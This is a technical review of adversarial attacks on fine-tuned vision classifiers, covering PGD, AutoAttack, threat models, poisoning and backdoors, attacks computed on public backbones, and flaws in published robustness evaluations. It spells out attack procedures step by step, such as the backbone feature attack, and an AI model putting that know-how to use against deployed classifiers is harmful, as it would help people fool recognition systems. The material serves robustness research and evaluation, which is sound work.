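# Black-box, adaptive and data-corruption attacks on fine-tuned vision models, and what white-box PGD tests miss

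## Fine-tuned image classifiers and the kinds of attack on them

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is an attempt to make it assign a picture to the wrong class. Many classifiers are fine-tuned, which means that a developer downloads a network someone else trained on a large, general collection of images and adapts it to a narrower task, such as telling bird species apart. Researchers commonly test the security of such a model with one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which they run with full access to the model's weights. A real attacker may not have that access. Some attackers tamper with the training data or the downloaded network before the classifier exists, and others study a defence and design an attack to defeat it. Fog and sensor noise can also cause wrong predictions without any attacker.

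### From a public backbone to a new classifier

The downloaded network is the backbone, also called an encoder. It turns an image into a vector of features, which are numbers that summarise what the image contains. The developer adds a head, usually one linear layer, which turns the features into a score for each class of the new task. If g is the backbone and h the head, the classifier is f(x) = h(g(x)), and its prediction for an image x is the class with the highest score. Reusing a trained network in this way is called transfer learning, and it reduces the amount of training data needed because the backbone already responds to edges, textures and object parts that most photographs share.

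Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, studied a typical example whose backbone was ViT-Base, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled images in 21,843 classes. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, converts each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between patches, and a small feedforward network, which processes the result. Li and colleagues fine-tuned this backbone for several tasks, using seven methods that differ in which of the model's parameters they change.

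Linear probing trains only the head and leaves the backbone as the developer downloaded it. In these experiments, it trained about 0.01% of the weights. That figure is consistent with a ten-class task, where the head has 7,680 weights (768 features times ten classes) out of about 86 million in the model. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights in both the backbone and the head.

Parameter-efficient methods train the head plus a small number of weights inside the network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction ΔW, so the layer computes W₀x + ΔWx. It trains few weights because ΔW is the product of two thin matrices. A 768-by-768 matrix holds 589,824 numbers, but two thin matrices of rank 8 hold only 12,288 in total. Li and colleagues applied LoRA to the attention layers and trained 1.19% of the weights. An adapter is a small extra network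 inside each block that compresses the features (by a factor of eight in Li and colleagues' study), applies a nonlinear function and expands them again. Using adapters meant training 2.03% of the weights. BitFit is simpler and changes only the bias terms, the constants that layers add to their outputs, which make up 0.13% of the total.

The choice of fine-tuning method affects security because the backbone is often public. After linear probing, anyone who can identify and download the backbone has an exact copy of everything but the last layer. LoRA and adapters leave the original weights unchanged but alter the final features, while full fine-tuning changes every weight.

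### Adversarial examples, the budget ε and PGD

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines x′ as an adversarial example of a natural image x if the model misclassifies x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget. For images, the usual distance is ℓ∞ ("L-infinity"), the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary digital image has 256 levels of brightness per colour, so ε = 1/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by one level, a change that a person comparing the two images would not see.

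The budget is small so that the change doesn't alter what the picture shows. The correct label then stays the same, and any new prediction is the model's mistake. Carlini and colleagues admit that such budgets match real threats poorly, since real attackers don't have to stay within them. They defend small budgets because they make robustness precise enough to measure, and because a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic conditions.

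Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally it would count only images for which the model classifies every x′ within the budget correctly. Researchers can't check every x′, so they test only those the attack finds, and a weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high. Robust accuracy can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects in 256 classes, several of the models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned reached about 90% ordinary accuracy, but their robust accuracy under PGD with ε = 1/255 was about 10% at the end of training.

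PGD is the attack behind most such figures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update rule essentially as follows:

x(t+1) = Proj( x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(x(t), y) ) )

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- L(x(t), y) is the loss for the current image x(t) and its correct label y. The loss is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Training lowers it, and the attacker wants to raise it.
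- ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up. The weights stay fixed throughout, but the attacker needs them to compute the gradient, which is why PGD is a white-box attack.
- The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is 0), and α is the step size. Every pixel value therefore moves by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss.
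- Proj, the projection, takes any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image and sets it back to the limit. Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 1.

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size, because of the ℓ∞ budget. Over a small step δ, the loss changes by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel value i. If no δᵢ may exceed α in size, that sum is largest when every δᵢ equals α times the sign of gᵢ, which raises the loss by roughly α times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and although changing each one adds very little to the loss, the increases add up.

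Li and colleagues used 15 steps of α = 0.25/255. A pixel value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit of 1/255 after four steps, and the remaining steps let the attack change direction as the gradient changes. A single step with α = ε is the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from many random points within the budget, and conjectured that attacks using only gradients would rarely find perturbations much worse for the model than those PGD found.

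### Four questions that define a threat

A robust accuracy figure holds for one kind of attacker, described by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds a fourth part, the stage at which the attack happens, in the current edition of its standard vocabulary for such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

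NIST sorts attacks into three categories by the attacker's goal. An integrity violation makes the model produce wrong outputs that serve the attacker, an availability breakdown makes the model useless to everyone, and a privacy compromise leaks information rather than causing wrong predictions. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict a class the attacker chose.

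Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture, weights and gradients, and NIST's broader definition also includes the training data. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but can query the model or attack a surrogate and hope that the result transfers to the target. A queried model may return a score for every class or only the winning label. Grey-box attackers fall between the two. One of NIST's examples is an attacker who knows the feature representation, which fits someone who has recognised the public backbone under a linear-probed classifier.

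*What may the attacker change?* It could be the test image, the training images, their labels, or the weights themselves.

Attacks differ in when the attacker acts. Evasion attacks change test images after deployment, while poisoning attacks change data or weights during training. NIST counts tampering by a supplier of pretrained models as poisoning.

The table applies these questions to each scenario. The numbers are NIST's identifiers, without their common prefix "NISTAML".

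| Scenario | Nearest NIST term | Wants | Knows | May change | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD test | White-box evasion (.022) | Usually any wrong class | Architecture, weights, gradients | Test image, within ε | After deployment |
| Attack computed on the public backbone | Evasion by transfer, grey-box (.022) | Any wrong class, or a chosen one | The backbone as published | Test image, within ε | After deployment |
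| Query attack with scores | Score-based black-box evasion (.025) | Any wrong class, or a chosen one | Class scores for each query | Test image, within ε | After deployment |
| Query attack with labels only | Decision-based black-box evasion (.025) | Any wrong class, or a chosen one | Predicted label for each query | Test image, as little as possible | After deployment |
| Attack designed around a defence | No separate class | A wrong class despite the defence | How the defence works, with or without the weights | Usually the test image | Usually after deployment |
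| Poisoned data, general damage | Availability poisoning (.013) | Low accuracy on all images | Varies | Training images or labels | Before deployment |
| Poisoned data, selected victims | Targeted poisoning (.024) | Wrong class on a few chosen images | Varies; often the backbone | Training images, sometimes labels | Before deployment |
| Backdoor through fine-tuning data | Backdoor poisoning (.023; with correct labels, .021) | A chosen class whenever a trigger appears | Varies | Training data, then the test image | Before and after deployment |
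| Backdoor in the pretrained backbone | Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) | Misbehaviour whenever a trigger appears | The backbone, perhaps not the later task | Backbone weights, then the test image | Before fine-tuning and after deployment |
| Deliberate cropping, masking or blurring | Evasion (.022) | A wrong class | Often very little | Test image, with no fixed ε | After deployment |
| Accidental noise, blur or weather | None | No attacker | No attacker | Test image, by accident | After deployment |

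Success rates from different rows cannot be compared directly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, explains that a targeted backdoor and a patch that merely degrades performance are different risks, so 90% success at one cannot be ranked against 60% at the other. A good score in the first row also cannot replace results for the two query rows. Carlini and colleagues hold that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) points out that a particular white-box attack can fail where a black-box attack succeeds.

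### Two terms that cause confusion

"Adaptive" describes how someone designed an attack, and "white-box" and "black-box" describe what the attacker can see. An adaptive attacker works out why a particular defence stops existing attacks and then changes the attack to get past it. The two ideas are easy to run together because most of the well-known adaptive attacks used the model's weights, and because Vassilev and colleagues, when they sort attacks by what the attacker knows, place adaptive attacks under the white-box heading. But an adaptive attack can be of either kind:

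- White-box: a defence adds a processing step that has no useful gradient, and an attacker with the weights puts a smooth approximation in its place when computing gradients.
- Black-box: a defence distorts the scores that a model returns, and an attacker who sees only those scores reverses the direction of the search whenever progress stalls.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) give the black-box example in *Dashed Line Defense*. On ImageNet, their reversal trick cut a model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%, although the designers of its defence had claimed it would resist adaptive attackers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) includes a test with another adaptive method that needs no weights, in which the attacker averages several replies to the same image to cancel out randomness that a defence has added. Mahmood and colleagues use "adaptive"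 more loosely, for a black-box attacker who queries the defended model for labels and trains a surrogate on them. This fits the surrogate to the defence's behaviour without requiring the attacker to understand how the defence works.

"Data corruption" also has two meanings, one of which is tampering with training data or weights before deployment. For example, an attacker might post bird photographs under the wrong species names on a website from which a developer later collects training images. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on training data by whether the attacker alters only the labels, only the images ("clean-label" poisoning), or both.

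The other meaning of data corruption is damage to the input image at test time, when the model itself is sound. For example, fog can obscure road signs from a camera without any attacker being involved. Li and colleagues seem to use "corrupted data" in this sense when they propose it as a safety test for future work, separate from the black-box and adaptive attacks they list under security. NIST's taxonomy excludes accidental failures. However, attackers also use ordinary image damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

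Each meaning needs its own kind of test. For accidental damage, an average over a few thousand damaged images is a reasonable measure, because nobody is choosing the worst case. That average is a poor measure of resistance to an attacker, who may find faults too rare for random testing to expose. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. Tampering before deployment is even harder to catch, since a model with a backdoor can score normally on every clean test image. The budget ε is not a useful measure of either accidental damage or tampering, because fog shifts most pixel values by far more than 1/255 and a poisoner may never change the test image.

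## What a white-box PGD test shows and what it leaves out

Li and colleagues used PGD to track how robust accuracy changes while a backbone adapts to a new task. They ran it every 50 training steps at first and less often later, which gave them about 2,100 measurements. The PGD tests covered five datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Caltech-256, CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). In total, they trained 231 models with their seven fine-tuning methods, including some for a separate test on DomainNet, where robustness to a change of image style did not show the decline described below.

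### Robust accuracy during fine-tuning

On Caltech-256, robust accuracy in models tuned with BitFit, LoRA, adapters or full fine-tuning rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to the final value of about 10% mentioned earlier. Ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps and did not fall when robust accuracy did. Part of the early rise in robust accuracy was inevitable, because the new weights start out random and robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. By the end, only about one in nine of the images that a model classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack.

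Li and colleagues attribute the fall to non-robust features, patterns that predict the class well on ordinary images but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation. In their explanation, the model first uses what the backbone already provides, then learns fragile details of the new dataset to gain the last few points of accuracy. The curves fit this explanation, but the experiment did not measure the features.

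Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuning methods by taking all of each method's checkpoints, keeping those that no other checkpoint beat on both accuracy and robust accuracy, and computing the area under the resulting curve. BitFit did best on CIFAR-10, with an area of 0.21 against 0.14 for second-placed LoRA. Compacter, a kind of adapter with fewer parameters, came first on the three harder datasets, though on Caltech-256 it scored only 0.34 against BitFit's 0.33. The paper's abstract puts Compacter 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256, but the areas in the paper's table give 24% there and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs, so the two figures seem to have been swapped.

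The paper also has a small mathematical model of why the number of trained weights should matter. The label y is +1 or −1, and each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, so η measures how well one feature predicts the label. The pretrained classifier gives each feature the weight 1/d and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. Fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of the weights. Li and colleagues calculate that 99% accuracy then requires

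η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d).

A larger k would let the model reach 99% with weaker features, which are easier to attack, so full fine-tuning (k = d) would be the most vulnerable.

This derivation has a mistake. Adding 1/d to a weight of 1/d doubles the influence of one feature, but the formula treats it as two independent features whose random errors partly cancel. When k = d, every weight doubles, so the sum doubles but keeps its sign, and no prediction changes. The corrected condition is η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (d + k). This threshold is 2.33/√d with either no fine-tuning or full fine-tuning, and at most about 6% higher in between. The model therefore gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be more vulnerable. The measurements don't depend on this model.

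Li and colleagues tested only undefended models and left defended ones to future work. Defended models can behave very differently. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a Swin transformer on Caltech-256 using adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples computed against its current weights. The transformer's earlier training had also been adversarial. After fine-tuning, its ordinary accuracy was between 78% and 87%, and its robust accuracy was between 50% and 57% under ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255, eight times Li and colleagues' budget.

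### How a PGD score can mislead

Suppose an attacker may use any image within ε of the original. A perfect white-box attack would find an adversarial example among those images whenever one exists. A black-box attacker with the same limit has to choose from the same images, so it can't succeed where the perfect attack fails. True robust accuracy is therefore never higher than the robust accuracy measured under any black-box attack with that limit.

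True robust accuracy is also never higher than the PGD score, but this doesn't show that PGD is stronger than black-box attacks, because PGD can miss images that fool the model. An image that fools the model proves a weakness, but when PGD fails to find one, the model may be safe on that image or the search may have been poor. Low scores are therefore more trustworthy than high ones. Li and colleagues' final figure of about 10% means that true robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 is about 10% or less, and their peak of 25% is also only an upper limit.

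A PGD score can mislead in three ways:

- **PGD misses the worst case.** Adversarial examples exist within the budget, but the attack doesn't find them.
- **The threat lies outside the budget or the test phase.** The attacker changes the image by more than ε, covers part of it, or tampers with the training data before there is a model to test.
- **The attacker doesn't have the weights.** Here the score may make the danger look too great. A robust accuracy of 10% means that an attacker with the weights can make the model fail on 90% of test images, counting those it gets wrong anyway. It doesn't measure how many of those failures an attacker could cause by sending queries and reading labels.

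The choice of ε alone can change which model looks safer. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared two adversarially trained ResNet-152 models, one trained with ε = 16/255 and the other with ε = 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the first was 41.0% accurate and the second 46.7%, but at 8/255 the first was more accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute a published disagreement over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks to differences in ε, and they recommend plotting accuracy over a range of ε. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, argue that an evaluation should also include other distance measures and ordinary image corruptions. Li and colleagues tested a single ε with a single distance measure, so their ranking of fine-tuning methods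 may not hold at larger values of ε.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Some failures of PGD are visible in published results. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2). They used four datasets and attacked each model with PGD, random noise and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They varied the budget ε from 0.001 to 0.5 and report the lowest and highest accuracy under each attack.

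On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM cut MobileNet's accuracy to 10.22%, but PGD cut it only to 69.62%. PGD can also reach any image that FGSM produces at the same ε. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 59% of the test images, although a single step in the same direction would have produced them.

John and Behmanush don't give PGD's step size or number of steps, but a step size that stays fixed while ε grows would explain the result. For example, ten steps of 2/255 move a pixel value by at most 20/255, or about 0.08, from wherever the search starts, while FGSM at ε = 0.5 moves it by 0.5. Li and colleagues' settings avoid this problem because their 15 steps could cover 3.75 times ε. Zhao and Bagchi found that PGD was stronger than FGSM, as expected, and that the difference grew with ε.

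If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 results show that PGD missed a stronger attack, and no second attack has to be run to see this. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can set every value to 0.5, because no value is further than that from the middle. Every image then becomes the same grey square. The model must give all of them the same label, which is right for exactly 10% of a test set with ten equal classes. Yet PGD never brought ResNet-50's accuracy below 23.20%. The other two networks also stayed above 10%, and on CIFAR-100, where the grey square would leave 1%, the lowest accuracies under PGD were between 4.10% and 6.53%. The paper doesn't state the pixel scale, and if the code applied ε after rescaling the images, 0.5 might not reach grey, though the MNIST comparison doesn't depend on the scale.

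The highest accuracies in the same tables, presumably measured at ε = 0.001 (about a quarter of one brightness level), are also odd. ResNet-50 classified 92.44% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but at most 51.15% of those with random noise. Noise that faint should barely lower accuracy. The highest accuracies under FGSM (48.22%) and PGD (49.39%) are similar, so something common to all three tests probably caused the loss, such as a preprocessing step that the attack code left out. DenseNet's results on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, are identical under noise and FGSM to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The numbers are too unreliable to guide the choice of a pretrained model, the use John and Behmanush propose for them.

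Researchers have drawn up lists of checks that would catch most of these problems. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) applies Athalye and colleagues' list, which includes the second, third and fourth checks below. The first check follows from John and Behmanush's results.

1. At an ε close to zero, accuracy under attack should match ordinary accuracy.
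2. An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step.
3. White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, and attacks that use gradients should beat those that don't.
4. A larger ε should never help the model, and with no limit on ε the attack should succeed on every image.
5. Random noise of the same size should do less damage than the attack.

The designers of the Sabre defence skipped the noise check because, they said, their threat model covered only white-box attacks that use gradients. That is a weak reason, because an attacker with the weights can also add random noise, and if noise beats PGD, then PGD is failing. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence.

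Shared software can also contain mistakes. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that PGD in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the image from its last step even when only an earlier image had fooled the model. This makes measured robust accuracy too high. Li and colleagues used one of these libraries, Torchattacks. If their later version still behaved this way, their true scores are somewhat lower than the published ones.

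### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a test called AutoAttack that needs no tuning by the person who runs it. It combines four attacks and counts an image as safe only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD with an automatic step size. The letters CE stand for cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
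- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss and tries to reach each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that takes the image across the boundary into another class, again with nine target classes. It succeeds if that change is within ε.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack that makes random changes and reads the class scores, with up to 5,000 queries.

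APGD's automatic step size addresses the problem that probably affected John and Behmanush. APGD begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best image found so far. The search therefore explores widely at first and then refines what it has found.

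The second loss is there because cross-entropy can leave PGD without a usable gradient. Suppose a model gives three classes the scores 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. The model's probability for the correct class is about 0.98, and the gradient of the loss is small but usable. Now multiply every score by 100. The order of the classes is the same, so every prediction is the same, but the probabilities of the wrong classes are now around e⁻⁴⁰⁰ or smaller. That is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stays where it is. This is one form of gradient masking. The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio, where logits are the raw class scores) avoids it by dividing one difference between scores by another:

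DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score. Croce and Hein found the problem in a real CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unmodified images, 79.67% under APGD-CE and 40.22% under the complete AutoAttack.

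Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with defences that involve no randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of them. One model had a robust accuracy of 32.34% under the best white-box attack in AutoAttack, but 20.44% under Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients. A white-box test can therefore give a higher robust accuracy than a black-box test on the same model and budget.

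The gaps are smaller for models that start from a pretrained backbone and then go through ordinary adversarial training. Liu and colleagues tested three of these on 1,000 ImageNet images with 100-step PGD. One backbone was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, one with SimMIM (which learns by filling in hidden parts of images) and one with CLIP (which learns from images paired with text). Croce and Hein tested two models by Hendrycks and colleagues that also used pretraining. For those two, the PGD score in the table is the APGD-CE score.

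| Model | Test data and ε | PGD | AutoAttack | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, from ImageNet-21k | ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.2% | 57.4% | 1.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| Swin-B, from SimMIM | ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.1% | 55.9% | 3.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| ViT-B, from CLIP | ImageNet, 4/255 | 46.3% | 42.8% | 3.5 | Liu and colleagues |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 54.9% | 2.3 | Croce and Hein |
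| Hendrycks and colleagues' model | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 33.0% | 28.4% | 4.6 | Croce and Hein |

A properly configured PGD test thus overestimated these models' robustness by 2 to 5 points. The error was 59 points in John and Behmanush's MNIST test, probably because of the PGD settings. Even the smaller error can matter when comparing models with similar scores. The two Swin-B models look equally robust under PGD, but the one from SimMIM is 1.5 points behind under AutoAttack. All five models had adversarial training, so these gaps can't simply be subtracted from Li and colleagues' scores for undefended models.

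Even a careful benchmark can contain a failed PGD run. Liu and colleagues report that a transformer called XciT-L had 57.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 55.7% under FGSM, although PGD is the stronger attack and should have reduced accuracy more. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.6%, so anyone relying on PGD alone would have overestimated this model's robustness by more than seven points.

A reported AutoAttack score may not come from all four components. *AGFT* (2026), a CLIP fine-tuning paper, reports scores from only the two APGD variants. Both use gradients, so the test omits AutoAttack's gradient-free component. *Indicators of Attack Failure* also describes a flaw in using AutoAttack for transfer tests. When AutoAttack finds no adversarial example on the model it is attacking, it returns the original image, which can't fool the target model either. Croce and Hein themselves describe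 AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### Should white-box testing be the default?

Carlini and colleagues defend white-box testing with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, such as a key. They add that the defender must be able to replace this secret easily and that an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. A model's weights are a poor secret by this standard, because replacing them means training again and an attacker can use the model's answers to train a surrogate that behaves similarly. If a fine-tuned model has a public backbone, most of its weights may never have been secret.

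Information about a model can also leak. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes a case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A misconfiguration at the facial recognition company Clearview AI exposed information about its models that an attacker could have used to build adversarial examples. But the paper concludes from its cases that real attacks typically begin when someone finds a way to query a model without limit, which is a black-box method.

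The case against making white-box testing the default is that attackers seem to have easier options. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also examined the phishing-page detector described earlier, which attackers had evaded with simple image edits. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winner was the last, so query counts alone are a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

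Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers should estimate all the resources an attack requires, including the attacker's time, and that a defence can be worth having even if it only stops attackers with limited knowledge. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends this argument to network intrusion detectors. There, outsiders can't see the gradients or easily query the model, and the input features constrain each other, which makes precise perturbations hard to carry out.

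The evidence about real attackers is limited because an image made with gradients may look like an ordinary mistake by the model, so incident databases might never record it as a gradient-based attack. Apruzzese and colleagues write that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also suggests that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best, although it doesn't test this assumption.

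The cost argument is weaker for fine-tuned image classifiers than for spam filters or intrusion detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a Facebook spam filter whose outer layers block attackers who send many queries. But someone who has downloaded an image classifier's public backbone can compute gradients on their own computer and send nothing to the target until the adversarial image is ready, so a filter that looks for suspicious queries could not detect the attack before then.

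White-box testing is therefore a sensible default for checking whether a model has a weakness, if the attack passes the checks above. It is a poor way to decide which threat to address first. A developer whose model scores 10% under PGD still needs to know how it handles cropped or blurred images, which an attacker can make with almost no effort.

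## Attacks computed on the public backbone

An attacker who has downloaded a classifier's public backbone still lacks the head and any changes that fine-tuning made to the backbone. The attacker can build a surrogate by adding a new head to the same backbone and fine-tuning it on similar images, then run ordinary PGD on the surrogate. Alternatively, the attacker can ignore the head and change the image until its backbone features no longer resemble those of the original image. The success of both attacks depends on how much the target still has in common with the downloaded backbone.

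### Running PGD on the features

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, call the method that ignores the head a backbone attack. It is PGD with a different loss. Ordinary PGD raises the classification loss, which requires a head and the correct label. The backbone attack raises

L(x, x′) = 1 − cos( g(x), g(x′) )

where g is the backbone, x the original image and x′ the altered one. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the loss runs from 0 to 2. The attack has four steps:

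1. Run the original image through the backbone and store its features g(x), which stay fixed from here on.
2. Add random noise of at most ε to each pixel value. The result is the starting point for x′.
3. Run x′ through the backbone, and compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels of x′.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step in the direction that raises the loss, keep the total change within ε, and return to step 3.

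The noise in step 2 is essential. If x′ started at x, the cosine would be at its maximum of 1, so the gradient would be zero and PGD would never change x′. The attacker needs no labels, no images from the target's training set and no queries.

A small example shows when this works. Suppose the backbone produces only two features, and the head predicts class A if the first is larger and class B if the second is larger. An image with features (3, 1) is in class A. The table lists three pairs of feature values an attack might move it to.

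| New features | Angle from (3, 1) | 1 − cos | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 45° | 0.29 | B |
| (3, −2) | 52° | 0.39 | A |
| (−3, −1) | 180° | 2.00 | B |

Moving to (1, 2) fools the classifier, while moving to (3, −2) gives a higher loss but leaves the prediction at A and widens the first feature's lead from 2 to 5. If the budget ε allowed only these two moves, the backbone attack would end at (3, −2) and fail, whereas an attacker with access to the head would have chosen (1, 2).

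The last row shows why the attack often succeeds anyway. If a linear head has no constant terms, reversing the features reverses the sign of every score, so the class that had the highest score now has the lowest. Nearly reversing the features is enough to change the prediction. In the example, the head predicts class B whenever the cosine falls below about −0.89, whichever way the features turned.

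Real backbones allow changes almost this large. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar attack on a small version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. The cosine similarity between the original and attacked features fell to −0.8, and accuracy on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, fell from 96.3% to 7.5%.

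Pulfer and colleagues subtract the average feature vector before computing the cosine, because some backbones' features all point in roughly the same direction. Adding 100 to both features in the example would leave every prediction unchanged, but the move that fools the classifier would then turn the vector by less than one degree. In their tests, the correction lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for one backbone and by half a percentage point or less for three others.

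### Two earlier attacks

Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) showed in *Headless Horseman* that an attacker does not need the head. They replaced a surrogate's head with a simple substitute, the distance from an image's features to the average features of each class. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the resulting images reduced the target's accuracy to 10.6%, compared with 11.0% for ordinary PGD on the complete surrogate, so including the surrogate's head did not make the attack stronger.

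Abdelkader and colleagues then tested an attacker who, unlike the previous one, did not know the target's classes and knew only that it used a public ImageNet network. The attacker picks a class that the network's original ImageNet head ranks highly for the image, then uses PGD to push the image towards that class, even if the image shows nothing from ImageNet. The target was a frozen ImageNet network with a new linear head for CIFAR-10. The attack raised its error rate from 22.1% to 66.2%, but random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4%, which is about half of that increase. The paper describes the target's backbone inconsistently, first as a ResNet-50 and then as "the same" ResNet-18.

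In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) computed adversarial examples on the original network and used them to attack a fine-tuned copy. They measured transfer by γ = (b − w)/w, where w is the copy's accuracy under a white-box attack and b is its accuracy under the transferred attack. For example, γ is 0.5 if w is 20% and b is 30%, and it is zero if the transferred attack works as well as the white-box one. Adversarial examples transferred better between a network and its fine-tuned copy than between two separately trained networks.

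Zhang and colleagues also report that fine-tuned models are more robust to white-box attacks than models trained from scratch. They used only FGSM, a single-step attack, so their finding is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' PGD measurements, in which robust accuracy fell during most of fine-tuning.

### Which knowledge matters most

Arakelyan and colleagues compared many attackers who all have the public backbone the target was built on but differ in what else they know. They fine-tuned 21 public backbones, pretrained without labels by nine methods, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds of cats and dogs) and Oxford Flowers-102. They trained either the head alone or every weight, and the head had either one layer or three.

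That makes 16 models per backbone and 336 in total. Arakelyan and colleagues report 352, which would fit 22 backbones. Each model was the target in turn, with the other models on the same backbone as surrogates. This gives only about 5,000 target-surrogate pairs, so the reported total of about 20,000 comparisons presumably includes several attacks per pair.

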